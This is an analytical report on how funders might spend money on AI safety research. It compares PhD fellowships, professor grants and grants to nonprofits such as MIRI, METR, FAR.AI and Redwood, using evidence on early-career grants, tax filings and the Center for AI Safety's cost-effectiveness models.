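The Future of Life Institute's $40,000 stipend is nearly $13,000 below MIT's rate for 2026–27, so an MIT supervisor might have to top it up. A fellowship can also cost the funder more. If MIT's tuition subsidy for research assistants doesn't apply to an outside fellow, five years of stipend and tuition would cost the institute about $534,000, a third more than a student in the example group.

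### What became of the fellows

Open Philanthropy ran the best-documented of these programmes for students. Its five classes had 40 fellows in total, with planned support of about $8.7 million. It selected seven people from more than 180 applicants in one round (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018) and four from 397 in a later one (Open Philanthropy, 2021). Its list of classes ends in 2022.

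There is no good public follow-up of all 40, but some of their careers are well known. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists Adam Gleave as a fifth-year student at Berkeley. He co-founded and runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, and he won an early-career AI2050 fellowship in 2025. Zhijing Jin, from the same class, is now an assistant professor at Toronto, and the Future of Life Institute lists 11 AI safety papers from her lab. Dan Hendrycks, one of ten fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020), went on to lead the Center for AI Safety.

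Noam Brown, who won his fellowship in 2018 while building poker-playing AI, went in a different direction and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. This didn't break the fellowship's terms, because Open Philanthropy gave fellows broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable. A funder that wants a particular kind of safety research would need narrower terms.

The Future of Life Institute lists 17 PhD fellows, six of them at Berkeley, and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four postdocs. Five of the institute's eight PhD fellows from 2022, including Jin, were also Open Phil AI Fellows. The two funders split the cost equally, so each can claim only part of the credit. All the fellows were already outstanding students when they applied, so their later success doesn't show how much difference the money made.

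### Evidence from early-career grants

The best evidence on that question comes from the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs in every field of science. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied it in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The "Matthew effect" is the theory that early success breeds later success, even among people of equal ability.

To test the theory, Bol and his colleagues needed winners and losers who were equally good. The Dutch research council ranks Veni applicants by review score and funds everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have almost the same scores, so which of them get funded is close to chance. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

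| Later outcome | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant, worth up to €800,000 | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Had become a full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more from four large grant programmes, not counting the Veni grant. That was more than twice as much as the narrow losers received.

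Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers chose to apply for the next grant, although they hadn't left academia or moved abroad more often than the winners. The losers who did apply succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with 44% for the winners. If the winners had succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of them would have won the next grant instead of 26%, so their higher success rate also contributed to the gap.

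Winning a Veni grant had no measurable effect on publications or citations. Bol and colleagues think reviewers of second proposals may have credited the winners for the Veni itself, though the grant could also have given winners time to write a better proposal.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners do better across several funders and countries. But among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of early winners later won funding again, compared with 18% of early losers who later won funding. The study attributes the effect mainly to winners applying more often, and finds no consistent sign that reviewers favoured them.

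These studies compare junior researchers with each other, so they can't show whether funding a student is better than funding a professor. They also measure careers and citations, not whether the research made AI safer. Machine learning researchers who are turned down for a grant can move to a company more easily than historians can, so a fellowship might do more to keep people in universities than the Veni grant did.

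The Dutch result on professorships is the most relevant to a safety funder. A hundred Veni grants cost €25 million, and nine more professors came from a hundred winners than from a hundred losers. That is about €2.8 million for each extra professor. The true cost is probably higher, because universities have a limited number of posts and some winners may have taken jobs that losers would otherwise have got. A safety funder can accept this if its fellow takes a post from someone who would have worked on another subject, but it gains much less if both are safety researchers.

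The studies also give funders a reason not to rely on each other's choices. Gleave and Jin have each had support from two of the field's funders. Both may well deserve it, but if every funder treats an earlier award as proof of talent, a little early luck can decide who gets most of the money. One remedy that costs almost nothing, suggested by Bol and colleagues, is to tell rejected applicants how close they came, so that the best of them try again.

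### A choice with $1.2 million

A funder with $1.2 million for direct costs could pay for the whole example group for two years, under a professor who has other funding. It could instead pay for three PhD places for five years, at $80,000 per place per year.

The group would provide six student-years, two postdoc-years and two engineer-years, as well as computing and the professor's summer time. The PhD places would provide only 15 student-years. If a postdoc-year or an engineer-year is worth two student-years, the group's work comes to 14 student-years, and the two options are nearly equal.

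The funder should count only the safety research that wouldn't have happened without its money. If a is the share of the group's safety work that would have happened anyway, and b is the same share for the three students, funding the group adds 14 × (1 − a) student-years of safety research and funding the PhD places adds 15 × (1 − b).

| Share that would have happened anyway | Added by the professor's group | Added by the three PhD places |
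|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 student-years | 15 student-years |
| 25% | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The two columns are so close that the better choice is nearly always the one with the smaller share of work that would have happened without the grant. A grant to a professor who had already planned half of the work, and could have paid for it from other grants, adds seven student-years. Funding the PhD places adds ten if one of the three students would have done the same research anyway.

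But funding a professor can easily add more safety research than funding students. If a professor would otherwise have studied image compression and moves almost the whole group to safety, perhaps 10% of the group's safety work would have happened anyway, and the funding adds 12.6 student-years. If three students already have offers of funded places with a safety researcher, perhaps 75% of their safety work would have happened anyway, and funding them adds fewer than four student-years.

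A committed student is very likely to use a grant for safety research, but is also more likely than other students to do safety research without it. The best junior candidate is therefore someone who is committed but likely to leave the field if the application fails.

Funders can use their rules to find people who lack other funding. The Future of Life Institute accepts existing PhD students only if they wouldn't otherwise have funding for this research. If a student already has a stipend smaller than the Cooperative AI Foundation's own, the foundation pays only the difference, so less of its money replaces other funding. By contrast, Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told applicants that the fellowship welcomed students who already had funding. For them, its main benefits were independence from a supervisor's grants and the company of other fellows.

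The professor's group would do its research sooner, which matters if such work may later lose its value. If there is a 10% chance each year that further safety research stops mattering, as in one of the endowment examples, the group's 14 student-years fall to 13.3 useful ones and the 15 from directly funded students fall to 12.3. But fellowships usually carry little or no overhead, while a 10% charge would add $120,000 to the cost of the group, enough for another year and a half of a student's time. The directly funded students would also have enough money to finish their doctorates, whereas the group's three students would depend on the professor's other funders for the last three years.

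A new professor who is committed to safety is often a better choice than an established professor or a junior researcher. They have a university post, can lead grants and may supervise students for 30 years. The funder's $1.2 million could still pay for three PhD places if it added $400,000 to each of three new professors' start-up packages. But few people fit that description in any one year, and unlike the other options, this one depends on a university making the right appointment.

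### Signs that a choice is failing

A funder that backs a professor should track how the group's members spend their time. Before the grant starts and each year afterward, it can ask how many of them work mainly on safety. If the grant pays for five people but the number working mainly on safety rises by only two, about 60% of the staff money has replaced other funding. If after 18 months no student is writing a thesis mainly about safety, the professor may have given the project to people who were between other tasks.

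A junior researcher's problems are more likely to come from the host. A fellow may rarely see their supervisor, lack enough computing power, or publish only on the supervisor's other projects. A funder can often fix these problems by paying for a second adviser or letting the fellow move to another group. If several fellows finish good doctorates and none finds a job in safety research, there are probably too few posts, and funding start-up packages would help more than funding another class of students.

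A funder that runs a competition can also use the Dutch method, because it already knows who narrowly lost. In five years, the Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, could compare how many of its 14 fellows still work on the subject with how many of the 14 applicants ranked just below them do. If the numbers were about the same, most of the fellows would probably have done the work anyway. With groups that small, a difference of two or three people could easily be chance, so the foundation would need to combine results from several years before changing the programme.

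## Comparing university grants with nonprofit grants

A researcher at an AI safety nonprofit costs a funder nearly twice as much as a member of a university group. Value for money also depends on how much safety research each person does, how good it is, and how many new researchers each organisation trains. These are much harder to estimate than the costs.

With overhead at Coefficient Giving's limit of 10%, the example group costs a foundation $660,000 a year. The group has five researchers besides the professor, so this works out to $132,000 per researcher.

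### What a nonprofit researcher costs

US nonprofits' tax filings show their total spending and what they pay their leaders and best-paid staff. The filings rarely show how many employees do research, so any cost per researcher is an estimate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is one of the field's oldest nonprofits. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports 28 employees and spending of $6.5 million for 2024, or about $232,000 per employee. The cost per researcher was probably higher, because the 28 include everyone MIRI employed at any time in the year, and some of them worked on communications or administration. If 20 of them did research, spending would be about $325,000 per researcher, though part of it paid for public outreach. MIRI's research that year was mainly on AI governance, which needs much less computing than machine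 learning experiments.

METR, which tests AI agents, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax filings. The six technical staff listed there earned an average of about $221,000, including pay that two of them received from a related organisation. At MIRI, benefits and payroll taxes add about 14% to wages, and other running costs are about $48,000 per employee. If METR's costs were similar, the six would cost an average of about $300,000 each.

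FAR.AI, the nonprofit Adam Gleave co-founded, paid less. Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*, a commercial copy of FAR.AI's filing, lists total pay of about $116,000 to $168,000 for three people in 2023. By the same method, the lowest paid of them would cost about $180,000.

Redwood Research's spending is a poor guide to the cost of a researcher, because Redwood also ran Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood spent $12.6 million in 2023 and $2.9 million in 2024. Its chief scientist earned about $315,000 in 2024. Redwood is probably much larger now than in its 2024 filing, given Coefficient's large recent grants to it.

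These filings suggest a range of about $180,000 to $300,000 per researcher. The comparisons below use $250,000, which is near the middle but may be low for a group that runs large experiments.

### Cost per researcher-year

A nonprofit researcher who costs $250,000 has to do 1.9 times as much useful work as a member of the university group to be equally good value. The ratio would be 1.4 at $180,000 and 2.3 at $300,000.

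But a university group may not spend all its time on safety. Students take courses and sometimes teach, and the professor may put them on other projects. If the group spends 60% of its time on safety, a full year of safety research costs $220,000, and the ratio falls to 1.1. If researchers in both places do equally good work, the university group is better value as long as it spends more than 53% of its time on safety.

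This counts a first-year student as equal to an experienced nonprofit researcher. If a student counts for half as much as a postdoc or an engineer, as in the earlier comparison of professors and junior researchers, the group has the equivalent of 3.5 experienced researchers, at $189,000 each.

| What the university figure includes | University cost per researcher-year | Output a nonprofit researcher needs to match it |
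|---|---|---|
| The grant alone | $132,000 | 1.9 times |
| The grant, with 60% of time on safety | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| The grant, with each student counted as half a researcher | $189,000 | 1.3 times |
| The grant, with both adjustments | $314,000 | 0.8 times |
| The grant plus the university's hidden costs | $174,000 | 1.4 times |
| The grant plus hidden costs, with both adjustments | $413,000 | 0.6 times |

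The last two rows add costs that the foundation doesn't pay. By the estimate in the section on overhead, hosting the group costs the university about $133,000 a year more than Coefficient's overhead payment covers. The university also pays the professor about $225,000 a year with benefits. If the professor spends a third of their time on the group, that adds $75,000 and brings the group's full cost to $868,000.

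A foundation that wants the most safety research for its own money can ignore those two rows unless the university would have spent the $208,000 on safety anyway. A government that funds both universities and nonprofits should include the hidden costs.

A nonprofit has fewer hidden costs, because its budget already includes rent and administration. In 2024 MIRI spent about $1.5 million on management and fundraising, or 30% of its programme spending. That is three times the overhead rate Coefficient allows a university, but well below the 51% of direct costs that the example group would pay at a 60% negotiated rate. The main cost missing from a nonprofit's budget is training, because many of its researchers trained in PhD programmes that universities and public funders paid for.

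An organisation's savings also affect how soon a donor's grant funds research. MIRI received $1.5 million in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from reserves, which still stood at $15.2 million at the end of the year. A new grant to an organisation with reserves like these may pay for research two years later, while a university group that would otherwise lose its postdoc in the spring could use the money sooner.

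### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed published attempt to compare ways of spending on AI safety researchers is a set of models built for the Center for AI Safety, which runs programmes to bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the models to events for machine learning researchers, and they also cover programmes for students.

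The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist hostile inputs). For each participant, the formula is

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

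Here s is the weight given to the person's role and a is their ability. Inside the integral, h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity, d the discount for research done later, and k the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

Most of the inputs are guesses by the center's staff and people who run such programmes. A professor has a role weight of 10, a research scientist 1, and an engineer or a PhD student 0.1. Research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today.

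| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Contest to detect hidden malicious behaviour ("trojans") in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
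| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Comparison: a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The result for the social shows how much the guesses matter. The event had roughly 350 participants, at about $15 per person, so the model's estimate works out to more than 0.4 QARYs for each of them, or about five months of a scientist's work. The organisers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Some participants were professors, whose time has a high value in the model, but five months is still a lot to expect from a social event. Even if the estimate is right, a funder couldn't spend $1 million on such socials.

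The two comparison rows most closely resemble research grants. Both assume that the money moves someone of ten times average ability from work with no safety value to trojan research, which the center considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A scientist's year of work therefore starts at 100 QARYs, and small discounts reduce that to 84. A student works for five years but counts for a tenth as much as a scientist and is about half as productive as they will eventually be, which gives 25 QARYs. Further adjustments, mainly for time, reduce that to 8.7.

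On these figures, a dollar spent on the scientist buys nearly five times as many QARYs as a dollar spent on the student. How strongly this favors nonprofits, which mostly hire experienced people, depends on the student's weight of 0.1. If a student were worth half a scientist, the PhD would give about 174 QARYs per $1 million, almost the same as the scientist.

The costs also don't match the tax filings or the example group. If the scientist costs $250,000 and a student costs $440,000 over five years with 10% overhead, the scientist's advantage in cost-effectiveness rises to about 17 times. With a student weight of 0.5, the scientist would still be more than three times as cost-effective.

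However, the comparison rows count only work done during the funding period, which leaves out much of the reason for funding a PhD. The models elsewhere give new graduates an average weight of about 0.67, because some become scientists or professors. With a 20% yearly discount, a full career at that weight is worth about three times as much as the five years of the PhD. Even if only half of graduates stayed in safety research, the group's later work would be worth more in total than its PhD research.

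The weight of 10 for a professor matters even more. If a postdoc counts as a scientist, the example group's students, postdoc and engineer add up to 1.4 scientists for $660,000, while a nonprofit could employ 2.6 scientists for the same money. But the grant also pays for two months of the professor's summer, which would count as 1.7 scientists and bring the university's total to 3.1. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a professor really contributes ten times as much as a scientist in those two months.

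The models' developers describe most of their assumptions as first guesses and show that reasonable disagreements about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. They also consider a 30% discount rate plausible and acknowledge that some people would prefer later research because it could use more advanced AI models. At the standard 20% discount rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. For someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year, it is worth less than three months of research at that later date.

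The models are still useful for identifying which assumptions a funder needs to settle. A funder can't use them to choose between a university and a nonprofit, because they include nothing that distinguishes the two. In the models, a scientist counts the same whether they wait six months for a contract or start right away, and whether they can talk to an AI company's engineers or only use its public product.

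### Speed and quality of output

Nonprofits can usually hire faster than universities, but speed alone rarely justifies paying nearly twice as much. If research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, starting six months late reduces its value by about 11%. Delay reduces its value far more when the research has a deadline, such as a test that must be finished before a model is released.

There is no reliable comparison of how many papers or citations university groups and nonprofits produce per dollar. Counting papers would favour universities, whose students and professors need publications for their careers. Redwood published causal scrubbing, its method for testing explanations of how a neural network works, as a series of posts on a specialist forum. A count of conference papers would miss that work, even if other researchers used it. It would also miss private test results that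 lead a company to fix a model.

Citation counts can be a poor measure of how much a paper affects what companies do. A paper on a popular robustness benchmark may receive hundreds of citations from people who want to improve their own products. A paper showing that a safety method fails might influence companies more but attract far fewer citations.

A funder that supports both kinds of grantee could make a better comparison itself. It could pick 20 university projects and 20 nonprofit projects on similar topics, list everything each produced within three years, and ask experts to score the work without knowing who did it. It could then divide each project's score by its cost. Deciding which costs to count would be the hardest part, as the table above shows, so the funder should do that before it sees the scores.

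### The case for universities

The best argument for funding universities is that they train researchers as well as produce research. Employing a scientist at a nonprofit for five years produces five years of research, while supporting a professor's student for the same period produces research and may also give the field a new scientist, who could train students of their own.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universities have far more senior researchers than safety organisations linked to effective altruism, which are short of people who can guide junior researchers. Even in the small example group, three students share one experienced supervisor, and the university pays most of the supervisor's salary.

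A reader's reply to the essay argues that those supervisors won't necessarily have useful things to say about how to do safety research, and that many students who work on safety in universities have advisers with little insight into it. The reader also estimates that organisations linked to effective altruism do "something like 70% of the value-weighted work", but this is one person's impression and depends on which research that person values. The point about supervisors is stronger, because a student can learn to design good experiments from almost any strong professor but may not learn which experiments matter for safety.

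Organisations outside universities also train researchers. Redwood has run intensive machine learning courses for junior safety researchers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues, according to one reader's summary, that some people in technical and policy jobs at safety organisations could do more good by helping others enter the field. If so, the training universities provide may be worth more than the research their students produce, though a short course or workshop might train people more cheaply than a $440,000 PhD.

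Universities have an advantage in credibility too. A tenured professor doesn't depend on a safety funder for a salary, and policymakers may take a warning more seriously from someone who could easily work on something else. Nonprofits are often closer to their funders. Redwood got most of its early money from Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked at the foundation, served on Redwood's board. Both had left the board by August 2024. A board seat lets a funder notice problems early, but makes it harder to judge the organisation's work independently.

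### The case for nonprofits

Nonprofits can organise themselves around research instead of degrees and academic careers. FAR.AI says its mission is to support research that is "too resource-intensive for academia" but not ready for companies to commercialise. It promises researchers the speed of a start-up and room for ambitious, uncertain work in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. This is advertising, but the argument is sound for projects that need several engineers to work together for a year. A professor would find it hard to put several students on the same piece of software because each needs their own thesis.

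Nonprofits can also build closer relationships with AI companies than universities can. METR, for example, works with developers on evaluations and incident investigations. A company is more likely to share information about an unreleased model with an organisation that can sign a confidentiality agreement, assign full-time staff and deliver a report within weeks. A university might not finish negotiating a contract before the model is released.

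This access to unreleased models limits what the researchers can publish. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says it often can't comment on its tests of these models because of confidentiality agreements. A student couldn't build a thesis on results that must stay confidential. FAR.AI has safeguards that a funder could ask other nonprofits to adopt. It caps revenue from AI companies at 10% of its total, discloses how much of its revenue comes from consulting for them, and refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition.

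A nonprofit's full-time staff don't necessarily stay longer than a university's. Redwood's 2023 filing names five technical staff, four of whom had left by the end of November. Some who leave go to other safety organisations. Tao Lin, for example, appears in Redwood's filing for 2022 and in METR's for 2024. The field keeps these people's skills, but the projects they leave may suffer as much as when a postdoc's contract runs out.

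Funders can also withdraw from a nonprofit more simply than from a university group. If a foundation stops funding a nonprofit that does poor work, the nonprofit may close. A professor who does poor safety work will probably keep their post and move to another topic, so the university bears more of the burden of failure. For the same reason, a good university group can survive a funder wrongly withdrawing support more easily than a good nonprofit can.

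### Effects on AI capabilities

Safety research can make AI more powerful or easier to sell. For example, a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also persuade more businesses to use the agent. This can happen at both universities and nonprofits, but the risks differ.

At a university, the main risk is that a student funded to work on safety joins a company and helps it build more capable systems. The Center for AI Safety's models leave out this risk because they assign zero value, never negative value, to research with little relevance to safety. For example, two of the example group's three students might go on to safety careers while the third works on capabilities. If a funder thinks a year of capabilities work offsets half a year of safety research, the group has in effect trained one and a half safety researchers instead of two.

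Donations to a nonprofit are most likely to subsidize AI companies when it works directly for them, because it may do testing that they would otherwise have paid for or done themselves. FAR.AI tries to limit this by charging for-profit developers market rates where practical. Using donations to test commercial products for free is more concerning, unless the nonprofit publishes the results or the tests cover dangers the company would have ignored.

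### Combining a university and a nonprofit

Some of the best arrangements use both university and nonprofit grants. The professor and students stay at the university, and a nonprofit employs the people the university struggles to hire. The Berkeley centre did this with BERI.

The example group could move its engineer and computing budget to a nonprofit. The university would keep $380,000 of direct costs, or $418,000 with 10% overhead. If employing an engineer on a competitive salary costs the nonprofit $250,000 and computing still costs $80,000, the total is $748,000, which is $88,000 (13%) more than before. The extra cost is probably worthwhile if the university would otherwise take eight months, a third of a two-year grant, to fill the post.

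A professor can take a grant through a nonprofit without founding one, by using a fiscal sponsor. This is an existing charity that receives donations and keeps accounts for a project that has no legal status of its own. FAR.AI was a project of one such sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, for most of 2022, and incorporated that October. A professor who employs only one engineer could stay with a sponsor permanently, though sponsors usually charge a fee.

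Alternatively, a nonprofit can host university students. The student enrols with a professor but does much of the research in the nonprofit's office, with its engineers and computers. A place costs $88,000 a year with 10% overhead. Having a nonprofit researcher spend a tenth of their time as a second supervisor would add $25,000. The total of $113,000 is less than half the cost of a full-time nonprofit researcher, and the student gets both a supervisor who knows the safety questions and one who can award a degree.

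Redwood's $1.1 million grant for collaborations with outside researchers supports a looser arrangement, in which the two sides work together on a project without sharing a student. This suits established professors, who may want a safety organisation's advice without changing their whole group. It also lets the nonprofit learn whether a professor is serious about safety before a funder commits to funding five years of PhD places.

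Mixed arrangements create conflicts that neither organisation has alone. A professor who also runs a nonprofit may be tempted to put students on the nonprofit's urgent work, even when it does little for their theses. The nonprofit may have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the student's best results. Both organisations can also claim the same paper as the product of their own grant when they report to the same funder.

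A written agreement can prevent most of this. It should settle who directs the student's work, who owns the code and whether the student can publish, and it should guarantee the student's pay if the nonprofit closes or the professor leaves it. The university will usually want to approve the professor's outside role, and many US universities limit such work to about a day a week. That limit may rule the professor out if the nonprofit needs a full-time director.
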